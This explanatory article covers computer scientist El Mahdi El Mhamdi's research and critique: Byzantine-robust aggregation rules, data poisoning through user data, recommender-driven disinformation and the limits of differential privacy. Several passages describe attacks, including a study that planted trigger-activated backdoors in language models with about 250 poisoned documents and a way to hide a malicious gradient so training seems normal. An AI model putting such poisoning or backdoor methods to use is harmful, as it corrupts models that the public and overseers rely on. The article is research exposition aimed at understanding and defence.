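# El Mahdi El Mhamdi on big technology companies, surveillance and recommender algorithms

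## Who El Mhamdi is and what he argues

El Mahdi El Mhamdi is a Moroccan-born computer scientist at École Polytechnique, an engineering school near Paris. He studies distributed machine learning, particularly how a system that learns from many contributors can keep working when some of them fail or lie. Since about 2019 he has also argued publicly that the largest technology companies' AI systems are unsafe, and that the programs that choose what people read and watch are already dangerous. He has made much of this argument with others, especially the mathematician and science communicator Lê Nguyên Hoang.

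The programs he has in mind are recommender algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or adverts each user of a platform sees. They learn from engagement, meaning the reactions a platform can measure, such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. When someone watches a video to the end, the program adjusts itself to show similar videos more often. Platforms train recommenders to raise engagement because they earn their money from advertisers, who pay for attention. El Mhamdi's objection starts from the fact that anyone with an account supplies a little of the data recommenders learn from, including people who want to manipulate the recommendations.

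### From Morocco to École Polytechnique

El Mhamdi grew up in Morocco. In *The Byzantine Generals’ Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019), a podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from AI, he said that he had seen as a child what lack of vaccination does to a person, and that young people in richer countries no longer see such cases. Vaccine misinformation became one of his regular examples. In the same year, the EPFL research centre EcoCloud reported, he called some recommenders the "killer robots" of today, arguing that they spread myths about vaccines and so help preventable diseases to return.

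A biographical profile lists among his honours a 2012 Breaking Borders Award, a prize for defending free speech online. The prize was given jointly by Google, which later employed him, and Global Voices, the citizen-media network that chose the winners. Global Voices' *Announcing the Winners of the Breaking Borders Awards* (2012) shows that one of that year's two $10,000 prizes went to Mamfakinch, a volunteer-run Moroccan news site that grew out of pro-democracy street protests. It names Hisham Almiraat as a co-founder and does not mention El Mhamdi. Google's announcement, *breaking borders for free expression* (Boorstin, 2012), does not mention him either. It describes only the site, which went from a "crazy idea" to more than a million visitors in under a year. Neither announcement establishes what part, if any, El Mhamdi had in Mamfakinch.

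A member of Mamfakinch told Amnesty International that about thirty people ran it as a collective without a hierarchy. In 2012, attackers used spyware from the company Hacking Team against it. Amnesty International's *How a hacking campaign helped shut down an award-winning news site* (2016) counts digital surveillance among the causes of its closure. El Mhamdi later wrote about spying on journalists and dissidents, using the phone spyware Pegasus as his example.

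He took his doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in Rachid Guerraoui's Distributed Computing Laboratory. His thesis was *Robust Distributed Learning* (2020). An undated Polytechnique Insights profile, *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*, lists him as both an assistant professor at École Polytechnique and a research scientist at Google; he has since left Google. He is also affiliated with the company Calicarpa, as are Hoang and Sébastien Rouault, another co-author from the Lausanne group.

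### Three generals and one liar

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed the Byzantine generals problem in 1982 as a puzzle about unreliable computers. In El Mhamdi's version, three generals surround a city and must decide by majority whether to attack or retreat. They can communicate only by messenger. General A favours attack, General B favours retreat, and the city has bribed General C. C tells A that he will attack and tells B that he will retreat. A counts two votes for attack and B counts two for retreat, so A attacks alone.

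Comparing messages does not help the generals. If B reports that C promised to retreat, A knows that one of them has lied but cannot tell whether C told A and B different things or B is misreporting C. With unsigned messages, no procedure solves this problem for three generals, and larger groups fail in the same way once a third of their generals are traitors. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, a failure in which part of a system may behave arbitrarily, even maliciously, and the rest cannot distinguish it from the parts that work correctly.

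The same difficulty arose in machine learning when companies began training one model on many machines. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters. In each round of training, every machine uses its own share of the data to calculate a gradient, a proposed change to the parameters that would reduce the model's errors, and sends it to a central server. The server combines the gradients, usually by averaging them, and updates the model.

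Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single faulty machine can defeat averaging, or any other rule that adds up the proposals with fixed weights. The proof takes one line of algebra. To make the average of all *n* proposals equal *U* when the honest ones add up to *S*, the faulty machine sends *nU* − *S*. For example, if nine honest machines each propose 1, a faulty tenth can bring the average to −5 by sending −59, which makes the total −50. The faulty machine has to know what the others proposed, and the proof assumes that it does.

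A median resists this trick. El Mhamdi illustrates this with a billionaire who walks into a room of poor academics. On average, everyone in the room is now a millionaire, but the median, the income of the person in the middle of the ranking, hardly changes. In the example with ten machines, the median stays at 1 whatever the liar sends.

A gradient may be a list of billions of numbers, and such lists have no ranking, so there is no middle one to choose. Two liars working together can defeat a rule that picks the proposal with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends a very distant proposal, which pulls the centre of the whole group away from the honest cluster. The other proposes exactly that centre, and the rule selects it.

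Blanchard and colleagues responded with a rule named Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. If up to *f* of the *n* machines may be dishonest, the server adds up the squared distances from each proposal to the *n* − *f* − 2 closest others and adopts the proposal with the lowest sum. A dishonest machine can no longer help another by sending a remote proposal, because the sums leave out the most distant ones. A dishonest proposal can still be chosen, but only if it is close to honest ones, where it can do less harm.

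The guarantee holds only if the number of machines exceeds 2*f* + 2, the honest machines draw their data independently from the same source, and their proposals vary little relative to the size of the true gradient. The last condition gets harder to meet as models grow, for a reason El Mhamdi explained in the Future of Life Institute interview, drawing on a 2018 paper with Guerraoui and Rouault. Honest machines always disagree slightly about each of the millions of numbers in a proposal. An attacker can add up those small disagreements and apply their whole sum to one number without its proposal looking unusually far from the rest. Training then appears to converge normally but produces a bad model. The remedy in that paper, a rule called Bulyan, needs three quarters of the machines to be honest.

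Practitioners now mostly prefer MultiKrum, an extension of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring proposals. MultiKrum had no proof of robustness until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), which El Mhamdi co-wrote. The paper measures a rule by the worst-case ratio of the squared distance between its output and the honest average to the spread of the honest proposals. With ten machines, two of them dishonest, this ratio is at most about 7.8 for Krum and about 4.4 for the version of MultiKrum that averages eight proposals. With *f* dishonest machines out of *n*, no rule can get below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), which is one third in this example. The possible damage therefore grows with the disagreement among honest contributors, which computer scientists call heterogeneity and which is high among the users of a social network.

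### From faulty machines to hostile users

Companies train large models mostly on user-generated data, such as what people write, film, like or share, and they check little of it. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) uses figures to show why this data is tempting. All the world's books hold perhaps 10 trillion words, while a billion people who each type a page a day would produce a hundred times as much in a decade. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, compared with 13 percent from books and 4 percent from Wikipedia. Recommenders have to rely on user data, since there is no other way to learn what users click on.

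Anyone who contributes to such data can also corrupt them. Data poisoning means feeding a model false or malicious training data so that it behaves as the attacker wants. In 2019, El Mhamdi gave the example of a dozen people in a house running twenty accounts on a video platform with two billion accounts. They comment early, draw replies and post follow-up videos until the platform treats them as authorities on one subject, such as gun control. If the platform averages users' behaviour, twenty accounts with that much weight can outweigh thousands of ordinary viewers. He acknowledged that academics cannot see how a real platform weighs behaviour, so he and his students ran their tests on public datasets and models instead.

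The 2017 theorem does not fully match this story, because a faulty machine can send the server any numbers at all, whereas a user can only post, click and type. In 2022, Sadegh Farhadkhani, Guerraoui, Hoang and Oscar Villemaud narrowed the gap by proving that, for two simple kinds of model (linear and logistic regression) and under some further assumptions, every attack through gradients has an equally harmful counterpart through data. The proof does not cover neural networks. El Mhamdi has since worked on the same question with Wassim Bouaziz and Nicolas Usunier in a 2025 article, listed by the Institut Polytechnique de Paris as *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*.

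Every median-like defence also assumes that most contributors are honest. In 2019 El Mhamdi thought this assumption safe for most subjects, because platforms could stop anyone from creating millions of accounts overnight, but not for vaccines, where opponents produce more content than the satisfied majority. For such subjects he proposed giving more weight to recognised experts, as drug regulators do. By the time of the large-models paper, he and his co-authors expected generative AI to make fake accounts so easy to create that the assumption might soon fail in general. They added that real users also write much that no model should repeat.

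### *Le Fabuleux Chantier*

Hoang and El Mhamdi set out their wider programme in a November 2019 French book, *Le Fabuleux Chantier: rendre l'intelligence artificielle robustement bénéfique*. The subtitle means "making artificial intelligence robustly beneficial". EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* reports the complaint behind the book, that computer scientists concentrate on performance although the ethical problems of computing are more urgent and at least as interesting.

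"Beneficial" concerns the goal a system is built to achieve. A recommender trained to maximize watch time does so regardless of the effect on the viewer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the book on alignment, the effort to fit an algorithm's objective to human preferences or, since people disagree, to the result of a vote among them. "Robustly" adds the requirement, also the concern of the work on Krum, that a system remain beneficial even when its data are wrong or somebody is attacking it. A search engine that gives sound medical advice until twenty accounts manipulate it into giving bad advice is beneficial, but not robustly so.

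The same paper takes the idea of mute news from the book. Mute news is the authors' term for important matters that get too little attention. Their examples include climate change and, in March 2020, COVID-19. The idea broadens the criticism of recommenders, because a program that promotes only true statements can still do harm by leaving out important matters.

According to *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020), an Avis d'experts broadcast about the book, its authors also regard superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, as a serious concern. El Mhamdi had told the Future of Life Institute that even a superintelligence would not be immune to poisoning, since any learner with a deadline must rely on some data it hasn't verified. He is wary of the ambition to build one. In 2025 he and fifteen co-authors published a position paper against treating artificial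 general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area, as the goal of AI research.

### The critique in four premises

El Mhamdi's critique has four premises, which need different kinds of evidence. How far recommenders shape what people see has to be measured. The claims about manipulation and privacy rest partly on theorems, whose assumptions may not fit a real platform. The claim about the companies concerns their motives and conduct, and mathematics has no bearing on those.

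1. **Recommenders already shape what billions of people see.** El-Mhamdi and colleagues reckon with billions of recommendations a day on YouTube. If only one in a hundred touches on vaccination, climate change or mental health, that still makes tens of millions of chances a day to mislead someone on a serious matter.

2. **Training on unchecked user data makes these systems easy to manipulate.** The paper presents this as a lasting trade-off, which better engineering will not remove. Securing a large model costs accuracy, and the cost rises with the size of the model and the heterogeneity of its users.

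3. **The same data collection exposes the users.** Large models tend to perform best when they memorise their training data, and a model that has memorised private messages can give them away.

4. **The companies in control have reasons not to fix this, and can silence those who say so.** If security costs accuracy and accuracy brings in money, a company that secures its models falls behind one that does not. On silencing, the paper offers its own history as an instance: a footnote reports that Google's approval system stalled it for a long time, because of one author's second affiliation.

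## Recommender algorithms and disinformation

### The "killer robots" comparison

In late January 2019, El Mhamdi compared recommender systems to killer robots in *Staving off disaster through AI safety research*, an interview on the Practical AI podcast. He said that when he told friends he worked on AI safety, they thought of rogue self-driving cars and other machines of the far future. He said he usually answered that "there are killer robots already among us", very primitive ones, and that people know them as recommender systems.

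He asked listeners to imagine a couple with a young child who search for medical advice on vaccines. They first find a video claiming that vaccines cause autism and that the drug companies are running a conspiracy. The platform then recommends a second and a third video with the same message. Parents who had searched for something else, such as herpes, might end up at the same videos. He pointed out that the World Health Organization (WHO) had just listed vaccine hesitancy among the main threats to global health, and recalled a WHO estimate that measles had risen by 30 percent. He concluded that "poisoned machine learning already kills".

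That conclusion goes beyond his evidence. The WHO's listing covers vaccine hesitancy from every cause, and El Mhamdi named no study that followed parents from a recommended video to a refused vaccine. He quoted the measles figure from memory and suggested that the host check it. He said that a system that maximizes one quantity, here watch time, tends to damage others, and that "maybe" this explains what recommenders do.

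His other example was a video claiming that the surviving pupils of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were actors promoting gun control. YouTube featured it on its front page, the pupils received death threats, and YouTube later apologised. El Mhamdi said he did not know exactly what had happened inside YouTube and would not call it a pure case of poisoning. A rule that resists outliers might have stopped the video if a few organised accounts had pushed it up, but would not have helped if millions of curious people had clicked on it, because the recommender would then have been learning accurately from its users.

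### How a campaign uses a recommender

An engagement-based recommender ranks posts by the reactions it predicts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's version of April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of reaction, including whether a user would share a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for two minutes. Angry replies count too. A disinformation campaign can exploit this kind of ranking because accounts that like, comment and share on instruction produce the same signals as interested readers. El Mhamdi told Practical AI that doing this doesn't require breaking into a server.

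Investigators have documented such campaigns in Morocco. *How inauthentic Facebook accounts targeted detained Moroccan journalists*, by DFRLab, a research group that traces online manipulation, describes 43 fake accounts that attacked the jailed journalists Omar Radi and Soulaimane Raissouni. DFRLab found that eleven of the accounts shared the same hostile article within 45 minutes and that some liked one another's posts. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the 43 accounts in May 2022 and linked them to a network of 385 accounts it had removed the year before.

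Another network operated for years without Meta stopping it. In *Hidden Networks*, an investigation for the Arab journalism organisation ARIJ, Sabir (2026) traced 143 accounts that pasted identical comments supporting Prime Minister Aziz Akhannouch's party under 529 Facebook posts between January 2022 and August 2025. Fake accounts wrote 62 percent of the comments under 19 news articles about an exam boycott by medical students. Neither the party nor Meta answered Sabir's questions.

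During a 2024 by-election in Fez, these accounts spread a misleadingly edited clip of an opposition leader, and the party's candidate won by 9,767 votes to 3,854. The margin does not show whether the clip affected the result. Mohamed El Ghalousi, a lawyer who heads an association for the protection of public funds, told Sabir that ordinary vote-buying still overshadows digital manipulation. The two investigations establish that organised fake engagement exists, but they do not measure whether Facebook's recommender showed the posts to more people as a result or whether any reader changed their mind.

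Fake accounts can also influence what real users post. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe campaigns that systematically like and share the posts of genuine users who already agree with them, which encourages those users to post more of the same. Because these users are real and their posts are sincere, a search for fake accounts will not find them, and a rule that discounts a dishonest minority gives no grounds for discounting them.

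Because a feed has limited space, whatever rises in it pushes something else down. A campaign can therefore turn an important matter into mute news without publishing any false statements. El Mhamdi and colleagues cite research suggesting that most Chinese disinformation aims to distract people from controversial topics. They also cite the sugar industry's support for research into the dangers of fat, which drew attention away from the dangers of sugar.

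El Mhamdi told Practical AI that he and some friends co-founded Mamfakinch in Morocco. The site's long investigations drew few readers, while a three-minute video of an activist talking simply into a cheap camera would become popular. He mentioned no attacker. Some of the neglect of important work comes from what people prefer to watch, and securing a recommender against manipulation would not change that preference.

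Disinformation also spreads without recommender algorithms. *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health* (Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi, 2020) gives the example of *Hold Up*, a French conspiracy film about COVID-19 that went viral on the video site Vimeo and through shared extracts. The paper also mentions a study that found large amounts of junk news in public WhatsApp groups. The case against recommenders therefore depends on how much disinformation they spread beyond what people would share anyway.

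### The scale of the harm and of the opportunity

The estimate of tens of millions of sensitive YouTube recommendations a day combines an assumption with YouTube's own figure that 70 percent of its views result from algorithmic recommendations. That figure is almost nine years old. Hoang and colleagues trace it to a January 2018 interview with Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer.

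El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that 1 percent of recommendations touch on a sensitive subject. They call these recommendations "potentially life-endangering", but the total includes good medical advice as well as bad. It measures how often a recommendation could inform or mislead someone on a serious matter, not how often either happens.

Hoang and colleagues focus on the opportunity to use recommenders to inform people. Health agencies usually broadcast one message to everybody, while a recommender can choose a message to suit each person. In an experiment they cite, 65 percent of teenagers who had read about the social risks of obesity chose a healthy snack, compared with 55 percent of those who had read about the health risks. Wide reach alone may do harm. In another trial, television spots urging people to eat five fruits and vegetables a day had a negative effect on teenagers' food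 choices.

They propose having experts compare pieces of content in pairs, combining the judgments with a voting rule and persuading platforms to promote what scores well, an idea that Hoang took up in the Tournesol project. They warn that reliable content must also be engaging, since bored users could leave for platforms with less moderation.

Both the hope and the fear depend on the premise that what recommenders show people changes what they do. Hoang and colleagues support this premise with a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users. Removing 10 percent of negative posts from people's feeds made their own posts slightly more positive within a week. This small change in tone is weak evidence that recommenders affect decisions as serious as whether to vaccinate a child.

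### What the poisoning theorem proves

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that no defence can fully protect a model that learns from very different people. Their Theorem 2 concerns *N* users, of whom *f* are malicious. Each user supplies a vector, a list of numbers such as a gradient, and every vector lies within a distance Δ of a common centre. Δ therefore limits how far honest users can differ. A rule receives all the vectors without knowing who is honest and has to estimate the average of the honest ones. The proof constructs a case in which it must fail:

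1. Choose any direction. Let *N* − *f* users report −Δ along it, and let the other *f* users report +Δ.
2. Suppose that the *f* users at +Δ are the liars. All the honest users then reported −Δ, so the correct answer is −Δ.
3. Suppose instead that *f* of the users at −Δ are the liars. The honest group now consists of *N* − 2*f* users at −Δ and *f* users at +Δ, and its average is −Δ + 2*f*Δ/(*N* − *f*).
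4. The rule receives the same vectors either way, so it must give the same answer. The correct answers lie 2*f*Δ/(*N* − *f*) apart, and any single answer misses at least one of them by half that distance, *f*Δ/(*N* − *f*).

Suppose Δ = 1 and two of ten users are lying. Eight users report −1 and two report +1. The correct answer is −1 if the liars are the two who reported +1, and −0.5 if they are among the eight who reported −1. The best compromise, −0.75, is wrong by 0.25 in both cases. As in the Byzantine generals problem, the honest parties cannot tell who is lying.

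El-Mhamdi and colleagues then apply the theorem to a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters and one malicious user in every thousand. The fraction *f*/(*N* − *f*) is about 1/1,000, and its square is about 10⁻⁶. They assume that Δ grows with the square root of the number of parameters, as it would if users could differ by about 1 on each parameter, so Δ² is about 10¹². Multiplying the two shows that no rule can guarantee a squared error below about 10⁶.

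The squared error of a million is large almost entirely because Δ, the permitted radius, is assumed to be 1,000,000. The error itself is the square root, 1,000, which is one thousandth of that radius and matches the malicious users' share. Spread evenly over the model, the error would be 0.001 per parameter.

Ordinary averaging comes close to this limit if the server first pulls any vector outside the radius back to the edge. Its error is then at most 2*f*Δ/*N*, less than twice the theorem's minimum. Under any rule, liars can therefore gain influence roughly in proportion to their number when honest users disagree enough to hide them.

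Proportional influence may still be dangerous if attackers can concentrate it on chosen parameters. An error of 1,000 that falls on only 10,000 of the parameters would move each by 10, about ten times the range among honest users in the example. The theorem gives the size of the error, but it can't be used to determine whether such a shift would put false medical advice in anyone's feed.

The theorem also does not apply directly to every recommender. El-Mhamdi and colleagues extend their result from averages to machine learning using a textbook problem in which the best model is the average of the users' vectors. A defence that worked for all learning problems would have to work for that one, so no universal defence exists, but a particular recommender may be easier to protect. They also accept that an honest majority is enough when users have similar data and each supplies a lot of it. But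 users differ most on contested subjects, which are also the most likely targets of a disinformation campaign.

The theorem's limit shrinks with the malicious share, but even a very small share can do damage where honest data are scarce. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included some documents meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden change that lets anyone who knows a secret trigger control the model's output. About 250 malicious documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data for the largest models, which had more than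 twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

A plausible reason is that honest text hardly ever contains the trigger, so nothing counteracts what the model learns about it from the malicious documents. The counterpart on a platform would be a subject that few other people post about. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a study in which YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones.

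The behaviour planted in the main experiments, producing gibberish, was harmless. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The experiments support El Mhamdi's general point that a tiny quantity of bad data can matter, but they don't show whether twenty accounts could steer a recommender that keeps learning from millions of new reactions.

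### Amplifying hostility and changing beliefs

There is better evidence that recommenders show people more divisive posts than that they change what people believe. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts those users followed. They then asked the users about each tweet. Because the comparison tweets came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, those choices alone cannot explain the differences between the two sets.

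The researchers measured the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.8 large. The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 overall and 0.75 among political tweets.

Users also valued the algorithm's political tweets less than the comparison ones, by 0.18, although Twitter had found in its own tests that its ranking kept people on the site longer. This fits El Mhamdi's complaint that a system can raise engagement to its users' detriment. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger fell, but much of the drop in partisan content came from removing the other side's tweets. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit cannot show how much disinformation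 the algorithm spread, because it measured hostility and partisanship, and a hostile tweet may be accurate.

The tweets the algorithm selected made users feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents, but users were reacting to single tweets they had just read. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election tested for longer-lasting effects. As Milli and colleagues report, Andrew Guess and others found in 2023 that the platforms' ranking had no significant effect on hostility between the parties, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiments began. In a companion study, reshared posts amplified political news but had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

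A later experiment did find an effect when it changed how much of one kind of content people saw. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. For a week, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, then moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added them to others'. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

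Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw about 91 percent less of this content became 2.11 degrees warmer (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw about 23 percent more became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But both intervals nearly reach zero, and the effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey. Reordering the feeds made no significant difference to sharing, liking or time on the site, although a larger study might detect a small one.

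These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Replacing a whole ranking system changes many things at once, and the effects of those changes may cancel out, while Piccardi and colleagues altered only the posts they expected to do harm. Their experiment shows that a feed can shift how people feel about the opposing party. They did not test whether X's own ranking had done so over the years.

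Experiments of this kind may also miss effects that work through other people. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, a review of 144 articles, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody in a control group is fully isolated from a recommender. A person with a chronological feed still reads what friends found through the algorithm and sees posts written to rank well in algorithmic feeds. If a recommender changes the habits of everyone on a platform, comparing two groups of users will understate the change.

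This gap matters for El Mhamdi's vaccine example, which concerns what whole communities come to believe. The experiments on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and X dealt with politics and did not measure vaccination. Testing his claim directly would require changing the recommendations shown to entire towns and tracking their vaccination rates. Outside researchers could not do this without the platforms' cooperation.

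## Data collection, privacy and surveillance

The data used to predict what people want also reveal a great deal about them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that recommendation and targeted advertising seemed to be the most lucrative uses of large AI models, and that both improve as a company records more behaviour. They warned that the demand for data also tempts companies to go beyond public web pages, to emails, shared documents and whatever people type on their phones. The most accurate models, they added, memorise much of this material and can repeat a memorised message in an answer to somebody else.

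Memorisation means that a model retains a particular example closely enough to reproduce it. Much of what people write occurs only once or twice. A model can learn from millions of sentences that "you" often follows "thank", but it can complete "my name is" for one person only if it has retained something about that person. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a model may have to memorise such rare examples to reach the highest accuracy, and experiments in which researchers extracted training text from language models. The heterogeneity of users' writing adds to the risk. Writing style alone often identifies the author of a message, so a model that imitates individual users well has learned to tell them apart.

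### The smart keyboard

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call smart keyboards perhaps the most insidious collectors of language data. These keyboards correct a phone user's typing and suggest the next word, learning from what the user has typed before. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages end to end, so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. But encryption begins only when the user presses "send", so these apps cannot protect a message from the keyboard, which handles every word in readable form. The paper argues that keyboards have this access, but it does not document a case in which a commercial keyboard leaked someone's messages.

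Google trained the models for its Android keyboard, Gboard, by federated learning, which was meant to limit the risk to privacy. Each phone adjusts the model using its owner's typing and sends only the adjustment to the server, so the typed text never leaves the phone. Krum was designed to protect this kind of distributed training, though here phones take the place of machines.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the belief that federated learning makes training private "an extremely damaging misconception". Federated learning aims to match the model that a company would get by pooling everyone's text on one server. If the pooled model would memorise a message, a federated model that performs equally well will probably memorise it too. Using cryptography to hide the adjustments that phones make to the model does not prevent this, because the finished model would still contain the message.

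Gboard's developers acknowledged in *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) that the risk of unintended memorisation remains. Suliman and Leith (2022) also found, in *Two Models are Better than One*, that a server able to see one phone's adjustment to Gboard's next-word model could recover the typed words with high accuracy. They tested this on a collection of text messages, not on intercepted Gboard traffic.

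Google has since changed the system. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Gboard's training in which phones upload the raw training data in encrypted form. Only sealed server hardware can decrypt the data, and only to run programs that Google listed in a public log before the upload. Outsiders can therefore inspect those programs, which they could not do under the old system. The programs must also add enough noise to keep the finished model from revealing information about individual users. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that such hardware currently has known security limitations.

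### Differential privacy

The standard measure of "enough noise" is differential privacy. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any dataset *D*, any dataset *D′* that differs from it by one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Under differential privacy, no result becomes much more likely because one person took part. A smaller privacy budget, ε, means stronger protection. One person's data can make a result at most about 10.5 percent more likely at ε = 0.1, and up to about 20 times as likely at ε = 3. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions. Developers usually meet the definition by capping the size of each contribution to the model and adding random noise to the total.

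The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one contribution. Some developers protect each piece of text separately, not each person, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that people repeat themselves. Suppose that each item has a budget of ε = 3 and someone mentions the same secret in five emails. The simplest way to bound the combined effect is to add the budgets. This gives 5 × 3 = 15, and e^15 is about 3.3 million. A result with a one-in-ten-million chance without the emails could then have a chance of almost one in three with them. This is an upper limit on the possible leak, not an estimate, and mathematicians have found tighter ways of combining budgets. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept this but point out that those guarantees also weaken quickly.

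Protecting each user as a whole solves the problem of the five emails, but not the problem of a large privacy budget (ε). El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite critics who thought Apple's ε = 14 in iOS 10 was unreasonably large. According to Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025) in *Privacy-Preserving Transformers*, Microsoft chose the same target for its SwiftKey keyboard. At this value, e^ε is about 1.2 million.

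SwiftKey also illustrates the paper's concern that companies may use differential privacy to justify using more sensitive data. Privacy law had restricted Microsoft to typing data from 2018 or earlier. Abouelenin and colleagues report that the company then used differential privacy to train on more recent typing. This gave users better protection for each piece of data, but Microsoft was now training on data it had not used before.

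### How many users private training needs

Theorem 1 in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* sets a minimum price for privacy. Like the authors' poisoning theorem, it concerns the averaging of one vector per user. Suppose that *N* users each supply a vector of *d* numbers, one for every parameter of the model, and that no vector is longer than Δ. For any differentially private averaging procedure *M*, there are then some data *x*, with true average *x̄*, for which

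E‖*M*(*x*) − *x̄*‖² ≥ *c* × σ(ε, δ) × *d*Δ² / (*N*² (log 2*d*)⁴).

The left side is the expected squared error, *c* is a constant, and σ increases as the privacy guarantee gets stricter. The unavoidable error grows with the number of parameters and the size of the contributions, and shrinks as more users take part.

As in the poisoning example, El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow with the square root of *d*. Replacing Δ² with *d*, and leaving out the constant, the logarithm and σ, gives a squared error of about *d*²/*N*². They conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore need more users than there are people.

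This conclusion holds only if the error has to be small in absolute terms. With a trillion parameters and Δ = √*d*, a user's vector can be a million units long. A billion users would reduce the minimum error to about 1,000, a thousandth of that length. The theorem adapts a result from Kattis and Nikolov's *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width* (2016), which measures error against vectors with a maximum length of 1. On that scale, an error of α requires roughly σ√*d*/α users. At ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, σ is about 3.7, so an error of one tenth of the maximum length would require about 37 million users, up to a constant factor, and a large platform has that many.

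Real training is harder than this because a model needs thousands of averages, and each uses up some of the privacy budget. Users' contributions may also point in such different directions that their average is much shorter than any single contribution. An error of one tenth of the maximum length could then be larger than the average. The theorem therefore supports a trade-off between privacy and accuracy that worsens as users differ more, but it does not support the rule that users must far outnumber parameters.

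Keyboard models are small-scale evidence for this. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) reports that Google had trained all of Gboard's neural next-word models with differential privacy. These models had about 2.4 to 4.4 million parameters, and Google estimated that each keyboard training task had between 0.8 million and 16.6 million devices available. In the smallest task, parameters outnumbered devices, yet the models were good enough to release. Training them first on public web text helped because they then had less to learn from users.

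Differential privacy also reduced accuracy less when there were more users. With typing data from 1.9 million SwiftKey users, it lowered the rate of correct next-word predictions from 17.05 to 16.31 percent. With 6.8 million users, it lowered the rate only from 17.27 to 17.17 percent, although the larger experiment also used more public text. The models in these experiments are more than 100,000 times smaller than the trillion-parameter models that El-Mhamdi and colleagues have in mind.

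### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it trained with differential privacy from the start. The model is a harder test of an objection by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who had argued that earlier "private" language models applied differential privacy only to a final stage of training, after the model had already trained on unprotected text. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the technical report, gives the model's privacy budget as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

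VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not people. The training data held 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so there were about thirteen protected sequences for every parameter. VaultGemma therefore does not show that a model can protect each user when parameters far outnumber users. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. Adding the privacy budgets for seven copies gives ε = 14, the same as SwiftKey's.

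Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge this limit in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model. If a fact appears in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but it can generally learn a fact that appears in many sequences. They add that protecting users, rather than single sequences, would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to which user.

The protection worked well in practice against one kind of attack. The researchers took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some text.

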